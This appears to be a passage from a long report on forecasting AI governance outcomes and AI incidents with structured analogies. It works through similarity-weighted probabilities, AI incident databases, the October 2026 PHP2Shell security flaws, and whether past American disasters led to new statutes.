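Next, the administrator writes a rule for which cases to include, before anyone examines how they ended. For the treaty question, the rule might cover every weapon since 1945 on which the United States or the Soviet Union formally proposed an international limit, whether or not a treaty followed. The administrator could then search a historical database for cases that meet the rule instead of relying on experts' memories. Green and Armstrong mention a database of conflicts since the Second World War that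 the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield built to help analysts find analogues.

Cases in which nothing happened need a separate search because people tend to forget them. For instance, American and Soviet officials held talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 but never agreed on a treaty. Researchers can find these cases in records from before the outcome was known, such as lists of bills, negotiation agendas and newspaper reports of warnings. They are often less well documented than famous cases, so their similarity ratings may be less reliable, but leaving them out would make action look more common than it is.

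The raters then score similarity on named features that could plausibly affect the outcome. With five features worth up to two points each, the total is out of ten, as in the original method. The works that Hatz reviewed suggest five for the treaty question:

- whether each side can seriously harm the other
- whether inspectors could detect cheating
- how many countries or companies could build the technology
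- whether leaders agree about the danger
- whether the agreement would preserve one side's lead

The features worth comparing depend on the question. The number of countries that can build a technology may be crucial for a treaty but have little effect on whether one parliament passes a safety law. There is therefore no general answer to whether AI is like nuclear technology. Green and Armstrong suggested that researchers test whether a more structured way of rating similarity improves forecasts, but they did not test it.

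Ideally, the raters would not know how the cases ended. Otherwise, someone who expects a treaty could give high ratings to every case that produced one, perhaps without noticing. One person could write short descriptions that stop at the starting point, a separate group could rate them, and someone else could match the ratings to the outcomes. The people who rate the analogues should also rate the target on the same features, since experts may disagree about the present as much as about the past.

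Blinding will not work well for famous cases such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most experts will recognise however carefully the administrator disguises it. The administrator can ask raters which cases they recognised and compare their scores with those of raters who did not recognise them. Excluding people who know the outcome also has a drawback, because experts in the conflict trial did better when they had direct experience of their analogues. People with that experience could help write the descriptions and leave the ratings to others.

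### From ratings to a probability

Policymakers often need a probability, which the original rule does not provide. Forecasters could estimate one by counting how often each outcome occurred, giving more weight to the more similar cases. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, describes similarity-weighted averages as the usual way to summarise experts' analogues.

So that an outcome with no analogue does not get a probability of zero, the administrator can add one imaginary case, or pseudo-case, and divide it equally among the possible outcomes. The probability of an outcome is then

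(*s* + 1/*K*) / (*S* + 1)

Here *s* is the sum of the similarity ratings, each divided by 10, for the analogues with that outcome. *S* is the same sum for all the analogues, and *K* is the number of possible outcomes. The table applies the formula to the Telco Takeover questionnaire, in which the expert gave ratings of 8, 4 and 3 to analogues that ended in outcomes C, D and B.

| Outcome | Weight from analogues | Share of pseudo-case | Total | Probability |
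|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: bid fails | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10% |
| B: mobile business only | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 22% |
| C: takeover near the offer price | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 42% |
| D: takeover at a much higher price | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 26% |
| Total | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 100% |

With no analogues, the formula gives each outcome 25%. As similar cases accumulate, the pseudo-case matters less. Ten analogues rated 8 that all ended in outcome C would raise C's probability to about 92%.

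Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) offer some theoretical support for weighting cases in this way in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*. They assume that if one set of past cases suggests a probability of 40% and another suggests 60%, the two sets combined should suggest something in between. They show that beliefs that meet this condition are a similarity-weighted average of what each past case suggests.

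The theorem does not specify how to measure similarity. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) proposes estimating it from data, by finding the weights that best fit past outcomes. That could work for house prices or medical treatments, but there are too few cases of AI governance. The administrator has to choose a scale instead, and the choice affects the result. Squaring the weights in the Telco example, so that close analogues count for more, raises C from 42% to 47% and lowers B from 22% to 18%.

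The pseudo-case also involves a choice. Freitas-Groff used the same device for questions with two outcomes, adding half a case to each. His estimates of the chance that a threatening invention causes human extinction ranged from 0.61% to 6.33%. The formula gives the lower figure for 81 inventions and no extinctions. The higher figure corresponds to about seven cases, probably because he had grouped the inventions into categories. Counting the same history differently changed the estimate tenfold. When an outcome has never occurred, its estimated probability depends entirely on the pseudo-case and the weight of the other cases.

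The list of outcomes has a similar effect. In the table, the probabilities of C and D add up to 68%, but if the administrator merged them into a single outcome, "the takeover succeeds", its probability would be 61%. The administrator should therefore settle the list before collecting analogues. If a reliable base rate exists, the pseudo-case would be better divided according to that rate than equally. For the treaty question, most of the pseudo-case would probably go to "no new agreement".

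A more serious objection is that every pooling rule did worse in the conflict trial than using the closest analogue alone. The trial measured only how often each rule's prediction was right, so it doesn't show which would give better probabilities, but the result is a reason to be cautious. When analogues are pooled, many poor matches can outweigh a few good ones. Ten analogues rated 2 have a combined weight of 2, which is more than the combined weight of two analogues rated 8. The administrator could exclude cases below a minimum rating, or apply the formula to the closest analogue alone, which would give C 58% and each of the others 14% in the Telco example.

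Some historical cases are also related to each other. The 1963 test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, came from the same Cold War rivalry, so they provide less information than two unrelated agreements would. The administrator could count such cases as one or split one case's weight between them, but neither approach removes the uncertainty of having few cases.

The final step is to publish the forecast with its ratings, rules and date, then score it after the deadline. Telco Takeover ended in outcome B. Summed over all four outcomes, the Brier score is 0.86 for the pooled forecast and 1.12 for the version with only the closest analogue. Both are worse than the 0.75 for giving every outcome 25%, but much better than the 2.00 for giving C 100%.

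One takeover cannot show which rule is best. An administrator who wants to use the method for a distant or unusual AI question could first try it on several dozen policy questions whose outcomes will be known within a year. The pooled forecasts should be more accurate than three simple alternatives: equal probabilities, an expert's unaided estimate and a fixed high probability of no change. The last may be the hardest to beat, since many proposed laws and agreements are never adopted.

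## Forecasting AI incidents from incident records

Two public collections hold thousands of cases that could serve as analogues of a future AI accident. Both collections are poor evidence of how often AI causes harm, though, because they depend on what journalists cover.

### What the records count

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, indexes "harms or near harms realized in the real world" by AI systems. Anyone can submit a report. Each incident gets one ID, no matter how many articles describe it. The IDs had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026.

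The table shows how many IDs editors added each quarter, based on the ranges given in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) and later posts in the series (Atherton, 2026).

| Period | New incident IDs |
|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 |

Atherton, who edits the roundups, warns against reading the 36% jump in the last quarter as a surge in harm. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led him to search local news there and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, and without them the increase would be 22%. Other new entries describe old incidents, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

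The IDs also don't indicate scale, since each adds one to the total regardless of how much harm was done. One covers a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part. Another covers a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona.

Some harms never enter the database because nobody knows that AI was involved. A person rejected by a hiring algorithm may assume that someone else was better qualified. Other harms appear only in local news that no editor has searched, as with many of the Kosovo cases.

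The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger, with about 19,565 entries on 2 December 2026. Software collects news stories, groups those about the same event and labels each event. An incident is an event in which AI has caused harm, while a hazard is one in which it plausibly could. The definition of a hazard is broad. Of the nine entries dated 2 December, six were hazards, and five of those were only warnings, including one from Elon Musk about human extinction. Another of the nine was Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, which dates from 2025 but was back in the news.

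The monitor's total is not a reliable time series either. It was about 17,629 when the OECD page's latest entry was from 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 in another OECD snapshot with an entry from 16 September. The reason is unclear, but it could be a change in how the software groups or filters stories. A plot of the totals would show a fall in AI incidents that did not happen.

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps, since companies would have to report incidents even if no journalist noticed them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. But its definition covers only a few grave events, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The law keeps individual reports confidential and provides for anonymised yearly summaries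 starting in 2027, so forecasters in 2026 had no cases from it to use. American rules on crashes involving automated vehicles, in place since 2021, are more useful because regulators publish the reports, but they cover only one kind of AI.

### Adjusting for use and reporting

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Possible explanations include more dangerous AI systems, greater use of AI, and more news coverage of incidents. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

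Suppose that reported incidents involving robotaxis rise by 50% in a year. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Trips | 10 million | 30 million | +200% |
| Reported incidents per million trips | 4 | 2 | −50% |
| Share of incidents that reach the news | 20% | 40% | Doubled |
| Actual incidents per million trips | 20 | 5 | −75% |

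Dividing reported incidents by trips, a measure of exposure, turns a 50% rise into a 50% fall. Adjusting for better news coverage makes the fall steeper. But if the share of incidents reaching the news had instead dropped from 40% to 10% as journalists lost interest, the actual rate would have doubled, from 10 to 20 per million trips. Dividing by use corrects for exposure but not for changes in reporting, and the share of incidents that go unreported is usually unknown.

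Even the first half is difficult for most AI systems. Robotaxi trips are easy to count, but a chatbot's use could be measured in users, conversations or hours spent working as an agent. If the number of users grows by a fifth and each user hands over ten times as many tasks, incidents per user may rise sharply while incidents per task fall. On the OECD monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That measure partly corrects for media attention, but not for use, and it could fall just because newspapers print more articles about AI companies' stock prices.

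The number of incidents can rise even when the rate falls. If the robotaxis in the example make 90 million trips in year 3 at the same reported rate as in year 2, the news will report 180 incidents, three times as many as before. The rate is the right measure of whether robotaxis are safe, but the total may matter more for forecasting whether a city council will ban them.

Recent years also need care because their counts are incomplete. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database's figures for past years continue to be revised. A forecaster who compares last year with the year before may be comparing a partial count with a nearly complete one.

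### Whether, how badly and in what way

People who ask for a forecast of "the next AI disaster" usually want to know whether it will happen, how severe it will be and how it will unfold. Analogues are more useful for some of these questions than for others.

Incident records are least useful for predicting whether an incident will happen, because they leave out the uneventful cases needed to estimate its probability. For example, nobody keeps a list of all the hospitals that used a diagnostic system for a year without trouble.

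The problem is smaller for conditional questions. A forecaster can't estimate the chance of a serious software flaw from a list of serious flaws, but can count how often mass attacks followed once such a flaw became public. Counting from the announcement includes the cases where little happened afterward.

Past cases provide a range for severity, but a few extreme events often account for most of the total harm. If one incident in 100 is catastrophic, a pool of ten cases has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophic incidents. The worst case in a small pool is therefore a poor guide to how severe an incident could be, and the pool's average is an even poorer guide.

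Analogues are probably most useful for forecasting how an incident will unfold, including who will notice it first, how long a fix will take to reach people, and which early reports will turn out to be wrong. These details recur even when outcomes differ. They are also hard to get from a statistical model, because someone has to decide beforehand what to measure.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

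A recent software emergency shows how such a forecast could work. Some 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, reports that researchers had found bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit them, and the flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

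The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them publicly on 21 October. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took sites offline that day, and that OpenAI's technology had helped find the flaws.

A forecaster on 22 October might have asked whether attackers would use these flaws to break into systems at 200 or more organisations within 30 days of the public fix. Break-ins on that scale would count as mass exploitation. The other possible outcomes are limited exploitation, affecting 1 to 199 organisations, and no confirmed break-ins.

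Four earlier flaws make an obvious pool.

- **Heartbleed (April 2014)** exposed data on a large share of the web's secure servers. Attempts to exploit it began within about a day, but few organisations confirmed a theft. One was Canada's tax agency, which lost about 900 people's social insurance numbers. The closest outcome is limited exploitation, though an attack could leave no trace.
- **Shellshock (September 2014)** let attackers take over machines running a common system program. They assembled networks of hijacked computers within days. No one has a reliable count of the organisations affected, but mass exploitation is the better match.
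- **Log4Shell (December 2021)** affected a logging tool inside a huge range of other software. Criminals quickly used it to install cryptocurrency miners, which suggests mass exploitation. However, an American government review board concluded in July 2022 that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted.
- **MOVEit (May 2023)** was a flaw in a file-transfer product. A criminal group stole data in the days before the fix came out, and the victims eventually numbered more than 2,000 organisations, many of them through suppliers. This is a clear case of mass exploitation.

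The table applies the adapted procedure, giving each case up to two points for each feature on which it resembles the PHP flaws. The ratings are illustrative, and those for the last feature assume that the PHP flaws were easy to exploit, as many people feared at first.

| Feature | Heartbleed | Shellshock | Log4Shell | MOVEit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very widely used software | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Attackers could take control of a system | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
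| Large operators got the fix early | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attackers active before the public fix | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to exploit on most targets | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Similarity rating | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Matched outcome | Limited | Mass | Mass | Mass |

The three cases of mass exploitation have a combined weight of 2.0 out of 2.5. With one pseudo-case split among the three outcomes, the probability of mass exploitation is (2.0 + 1/3) / (2.5 + 1), or 67%. The original rule gives the same answer because the two closest analogues both ended in mass exploitation.

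On 22 October, however, Germany's cybersecurity agency said the flaws were more complicated to exploit than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). This should have made mass exploitation less likely. Changing the last feature to match lowers the ratings of Heartbleed, Shellshock and MOVEit by two points each and leaves Log4Shell's unchanged, but the probability stays at 67%.

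None of the four flaws was really hard to exploit, so the new information makes the whole pool less relevant without favouring either outcome, and the forecast does not change. A person would probably have noticed this and lowered the forecast, which is a reason to let experts see the result before it is released and record any disagreement.

The pool also leaves out less eventful cases that people forget. A better rule would include every flaw that prompted official warnings of mass attacks, whatever followed. That would add BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that Microsoft fixed in May 2019. Attackers found it hard to exploit reliably, and researchers did not report attacks until November. The rule would probably also add a 2022 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, which people feared would be a second Heartbleed until OpenSSL's developers downgraded its severity on the day of the fix. Both cases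 count as having no confirmed break-ins within 30 days, and a rating of 5 for each seems reasonable.

The next table shows how the forecast changes as each choice is added to the ones above it. The Brier scores assume that mass exploitation did not happen.

| Choice | Probability of mass exploitation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Four famous flaws, PHP assumed easy to exploit | 67% | 0.44 |
| PHP known to be hard to exploit | 67% | 0.44 |
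| BlueKeep and the 2022 OpenSSL flaw added | 50% | 0.25 |
| Log4Shell matched to limited exploitation | 32% | 0.10 |

All four forecasts use real history and the same formula. The two choices that matter most are which cases to include and how to describe what happened with Log4Shell, which well-informed people still disagree about.

### What happened after the fix

The answer depends on what counts as exploitation. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and describes "mass activity" soon after the fix. Constantin reports that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A question about attempts would have resolved "yes" within a day or so.

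Break-ins were much rarer. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October one researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks, all on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. The security company Palo Alto Networks had blamed the flaws for an attack on a European government agency, but withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers got in. A forecaster who scored the question that weekend, before the withdrawal, might have counted the agency as a victim.

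Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described the first substantial campaign. The security firm Dream found that attackers, whom it believes to be Chinese, had searched about 19,000 firewalls, chosen 240 as targets and broken into 24. Another firm, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful attacks. The reported exploitation was limited, well short of 200 organisations.

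The evidence for November is less complete. A 4 November headline by Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, describes an exploit that "ravages servers". This is probably the firewall campaign, because the headline also mentions a chain of flaws, but "ravages" is too strong a word for 24 firewalls. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which would be a strange question if attackers had broken into hundreds of organisations by then. "Limited" is the best match on this evidence, although victims sometimes discover a break-in months later.

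Experts' own judgment had not done obviously better than forecasts based on the famous cases. Whittaker admits he had expected a wave of mass hacks. He attributes its absence to early fixes for large hosts, the difficulty of exploiting the flaws and, he thinks, some luck. The alarm probably helped too, since administrators rushed to install the fix or took their sites down. If so, a forecast of 67% could have been reasonable for a world in which people did less in response. Forecasts of preventable harm always have this problem, and the simplest remedy is to state which response the forecast assumes.

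The analogues were a better guide to how the episode would unfold. In all four famous cases, attackers struck within days of the fix or before it, and the number of victims stayed uncertain for weeks. The same happened with the PHP flaws. Old devices that nobody updates are likely to remain targets for a long time.

### How hindsight flatters the exercise

This demonstration is weak evidence for the method because the outcome was known before anyone built the pool. Ease of exploitation appears among the features partly because experts later used it to explain why the attacks fizzled, and BlueKeep is an apt analogue for the same reason. A forecaster working on 22 October might have included neither. Someone who already knew the outcome could get roughly the same improvement, from 67% to 32%, by making a few sensible corrections.

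The question has the same weakness. A threshold of 20 organisations might have changed the outcome to "yes", depending on how many separate organisations owned the 24 firewalls. The 30-day window also affects the result. The WannaCry attack of 2017 would have counted as a "no" because it came about two months after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. The only real protection is to publish the question, the inclusion rule and the ratings before the outcome is known.

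Even a pool built in advance could mislead in the next case. The attackers in the firewall campaign had to tailor their exploit to each kind of target, and Dream found signs that they used AI tools, including Claude Code and DeepSeek. If AI makes this tailoring easy, the difficulty of exploiting a flaw will offer less protection than it did with BlueKeep. In early November, British officials saw AI speeding up the discovery of flaws but no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the same agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), so ratings for flaws from 2014 may already need lowering.

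### Statistical forecasts of security incidents

Cybersecurity has enough recorded incidents that forecasters can use a statistical model instead of structured analogies. The model learns from thousands of cases, and no one has to rate their similarity. In *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models*, Fesenko, Harel and colleagues (2026) built such a model from more than 15,700 incidents since 2014. It estimates an organisation's risk of a publicly reported incident, mainly over the next 30 days.

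The system searches news articles and podcast transcripts from the previous nine months for passages about the organisation, its industry and its country. A language model turns these passages into numbers, and a second model learns which patterns tended to precede incidents. The researchers also tried adding the technical signs of poor security that earlier models had relied on, such as badly configured networks.

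| Data used | Accuracy (ROC AUC) |
|---|---|
| News and podcasts only | 71.4% |
| Technical data only | 77.5% |
| Both | 81.3% |

The measure, ROC AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen victim than to a randomly chosen organisation that had no incident. Guessing would score 50%. The combined model is therefore good at ranking organisations by risk, but a good ranking can still produce mostly false alarms when incidents are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 organisations will have an incident next month, a model with about this AUC might flag 70 of the 100, along with about 23,000 others. Only about one in 330 of the flagged organisations would have an incident, which is three times the average risk. That might be useful to an insurer but would not help much with a decision about a single organisation.

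Fesenko and colleagues were more careful with their data than most users of incident records. They corrected the dates of 4,700 incidents, typically by 25 days, because the original dataset often recorded when an article appeared instead of when the attack happened. In a 30-day forecast, an error of that size can make a correct prediction count as wrong. They also chose a language model whose training data ended in 2022, which limits the leakage of known outcomes into its forecasts. They could not correct for incidents that companies never disclosed, or for the extra news coverage that famous organisations receive.

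A closer rival for the PHP question is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, published by an association of security response teams. Each day it estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a particular flaw in the next 30 days. It avoids the bias towards famous cases because it is trained on a very large number of flaws, most of which attackers ignore. But it forecasts attempts, which ran into the millions in October 2026, rather than successful mass break-ins.

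Neither approach transfers easily to AI incidents. A model like the one Fesenko and colleagues built needs data on organisations that had no incident as well as those that did, and the AI databases contain only organisations that had one. It also works only if the future resembles the data, so it would be of little use for predicting a kind of accident that has never happened.

The two methods can still be combined by using statistics to set the base rate for dividing the pseudo-case. If only 5% of flaws that caused a similar alarm had led to mass exploitation, the forecast from the four famous cases, made once the flaws were known to be hard to exploit, would fall from 67% to 57%. With the two quieter cases added and Log4Shell matched to limited exploitation, it would fall from 32% to 24%. The base rate changes the forecast less than the choice of cases does, because the formula gives it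 the weight of only one case. An administrator who trusts the base rate more than the analogues should give it a larger weight, fixed in advance.

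## Forecasting how governments respond to an AI crisis

Many people who work on AI governance expect a serious accident to produce new laws. American history gives this some support, since Congress passed a binding statute within two years of five of the ten disasters and scandals examined below. But the resulting forecast ranges from about a third to about two thirds with small changes to the deadline or to the definition of a statute, and the short record of AI law contains evidence for and against the expectation.

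### When disasters change the law

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and political attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984, in a theory of why governments take up some problems and ignore others. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises the theory as three streams: problems competing for attention, policies already worked out, and politics, including the public mood and which party holds power. When the streams join, a policy window opens, and people who have been promoting a solution for years get a chance to pass it. A disaster acts mainly on the problem stream, so the window can close with nothing passed if nobody has a workable bill or the people in power oppose it.

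Thomas Birkland tightened Kingdon's loose definition of a focusing event. His "potential focusing event" is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or a sign of future harm. It affects a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. He added "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will attract, which is a problem for forecasters.

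*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led to less concrete results because its effects were hard to see and nuclear politics was already polarised. DeLeo and colleagues say that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, and that pressure usually builds over several events. They also note that school shootings get a lot of attention but rarely change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

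None of this shows how often disasters lead to laws. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call the link between crises and new statutes a "commonplace assertion" among scholars. The case studies behind it often start from laws that were passed. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, say they chose crises that were followed by regulatory change because they wanted to know how regulation changes, not whether it does.

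In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied 85 countries that had graded their own progress on 22 disaster-protection activities. They checked whether grades rose more from 2007–2011 to 2011–2015 in countries that had suffered unusually frequent or severe disasters in the earlier period. About three quarters of the countries reported progress, but the hard-hit ones reported no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less.

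This finding seriously weakens the idea that disasters drive reform, but it doesn't rule out reform after an AI disaster. Governments assessed their own work, and the study pooled floods and storms, for which there was no company to blame. The finding also shows why forecasters need a comparison with quiet years. If most governments tighten their rules anyway, a new law after a disaster may have little to do with the disaster.

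### The argument that a crisis could break the deadlock

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House. They think binding international rules are nearly impossible at present. The United States sees no reason to constrain its own companies by treaty, China will not give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and smaller countries worry about losing access to the technology. They say a crisis could change this by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation, but they don't claim that it would, or that the resulting rules would be good.

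The evidence comes mainly from three crises, which Chatham House chose because the responses differed.

| Crisis | Response | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks and finance ministries intervened with emergency powers | Tighter bank capital rules (Basel III), the Financial Stability Board, and the Dodd-Frank Act in the US |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Technical experts in companies and government shared information informally | Stronger national cyber authorities in the UK, but very little international governance |
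| COVID-19 | Countries improvised separately | A pandemic agreement with weak or non-binding provisions |

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, grew out of an earlier forum, and central banks already had staff who understood bank failures. Their supporting case is Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in April 1986. By September, countries had adopted two binding conventions, one on warning each other about nuclear accidents and one on helping afterwards. They negotiated both at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which already existed.

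Chatham House recommends drafting treaties in advance and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. It cites as a precedent an American-led draft on phasing out hydrofluorocarbons (a group of greenhouse gases), which was ready years before countries agreed to the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Preparing this way takes little effort compared with improvising, and it would be sensible even if a crisis had only a modest chance of leading to a treaty.

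The three cases can't show how large that chance is. Wilkinson and colleagues write that durable international regimes rarely come from foresight alone and more often follow failures. Even if that is right, a forecaster needs to know how often a crisis leads to a regime, which also depends on how many crises led to none. Suppose that eight of ten regimes followed a crisis, but that there were 100 crises of similar size. Then only 8% of the crises led to a regime.

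Three cases are also too few to separate the causes. Chatham House attributes the success of the financial crisis response to four conditions: harm to all the major economies, existing institutions, a shared understanding of the cause, and concentrated authority. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and three cases cover at most three of them. The explanation also differs between the successes. The response to the financial crisis supposedly worked because the crisis hurt everyone and brought in the most powerful officials, while the response to WannaCry supposedly worked because the attack was small enough for experts to handle without those officials. An AI crisis of almost any size would resemble one of these two.

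Nuclear accidents allow a better test of the claim about institutions, because the IAEA already existed for all three of the best-known ones. Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no treaty, Chernobyl led to two within five months, and Fukushima in 2011 led to a non-binding action plan. So an existing institution may be necessary, but it clearly isn't enough. The accidents also differed in other ways, since Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders and the most obvious treaties already existed by 2011. Similarly, the World Health Organization had existed for 70 years before COVID-19. Chatham House replies that the WHO was too weak, which is plausible, but it is easy to call an institution too weak after the response has failed.

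COVID-19 is also an odd choice of focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it doesn't meet Birkland's definition, because it spread over months, was not confined to one place and did not surprise experts. An AI crisis could be similar, with a long run of frauds and hacks instead of a single disaster. Explosions and oil spills would then be the wrong analogues to base a forecast on.

### A statute within 24 months

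A treaty needs many governments to agree, so a national law should be easier to forecast. The forecasting question needs to name a country, because at least one of nearly 200 countries will almost always pass some binding statute within 24 months of a major AI disaster. A usable question would be: "If an AI system causes at least 50 deaths in the United States in 2027, will a federal statute that puts new legal duties on AI companies become law within 24 months?"

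The table lists ten possible analogues. Each response time runs from when the American public learned of the harm to when the president signed the law.

| Event | Start | Statute | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent | October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 |
| Thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects | July 1962 | Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments, October 1962 | 3 |
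| Bhopal, a gas leak at an American company's plant in India | December 1984 | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, October 1986 | 22 |
| *Exxon Valdez* | March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 |
| Financial crisis | September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | 22 |
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | None (disputed) | – |
| Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig blowout | April 2010 | None | – |
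| Sandy Hook, a school shooting | December 2012 | None | – |
| Equifax, a data breach at a credit bureau | September 2017 | None (disputed) | – |
| Cambridge Analytica, misuse of Facebook data | March 2018 | None | – |

A forecaster who remembered only the first five cases would see a base rate of 100% and think a statute almost certain. The base rate across all ten cases is 50%.

### Disputed codings

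Several of these entries could reasonably be classified the opposite way. In June 1980, 15 months after Three Mile Island, Congress made emergency planning a condition of new reactor licences and raised the maximum fine for a safety violation from $5,000 to $100,000. These changes were binding, but Congress made them in a routine bill authorising the nuclear regulator's budget. Most histories overlook them and credit the regulator's own reforms.

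The Equifax breach exposed the data of about 147 million Americans. Eight months later, a banking law required credit bureaus to let people freeze their credit files for free. This too was a new duty on the industry responsible, but it did nothing to make the bureaus protect data better, and most of the law loosened the rules that Congress had put on banks after 2008.

Deepwater Horizon is a clearer "no". The 2010 blowout killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill. The House of Representatives passed a drilling safety bill that July, and the Senate never voted on it. A law in July 2012 sent most of the resulting fines to the Gulf states, but it came 26 months after the blowout and didn't make drilling safer.

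The start of the financial crisis is also debatable. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Introduction*, date the full panic to the fall of 2008, when Lehman Brothers failed. Dodd-Frank followed 22 months later. If the crisis began with the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns that March, Dodd-Frank took 28 months and missed the deadline. For Bhopal, it is unclear which accident mattered. A leak at the same company's plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital in August 1985, and it may have worried Congress as much as the thousands of deaths in India did.

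Even in the clearest cases of a disaster leading to a law, a bill was already in progress. The 1938 drug law had been before Congress since 1933, before the elixir killed 107 people, according to FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) reports that legislators had settled most of their arguments by 1937 but the bill had stalled, and the deaths hastened its passage. According to FDA's *1938 Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, the public outcry also reshaped the sections on drugs. Senator Estes Kefauver likewise had a drug bill in progress before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. These laws might have passed eventually without a disaster, which matters for estimating a disaster's effect but not for forecasting whether a statute will pass.

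### Ratings and results

The next table rates the ten cases on features that could affect the response. The ratings assume an AI disaster that kills dozens of Americans and that investigators trace to one company's model. They also assume that Congress already has bills available, no agency has strong powers over AI, and the president resists new legislation. Each feature is worth up to two points, and the ratings are illustrative.

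| Event | Deaths or injuries in the US | Clear culprit | Bill pending | Weak regulator | President resists | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Thalidomide | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Bhopal | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| *Exxon Valdez* | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Financial crisis | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Three Mile Island | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Deepwater Horizon | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
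| Sandy Hook | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Equifax | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Cambridge Analytica | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The original rule uses only the closest analogue, sulfanilamide, and forecasts a statute. With one pseudo-case split evenly between "statute" and "no statute", the pooled formula gives the probabilities in the table below. Each row after the second changes one thing in the second row.

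| Choice | Cases with a statute | Equal weights | Weighted by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five cases only | 5 of 5 | 92% | 86% |
| All ten cases | 5 of 10 | 50% | 53% |
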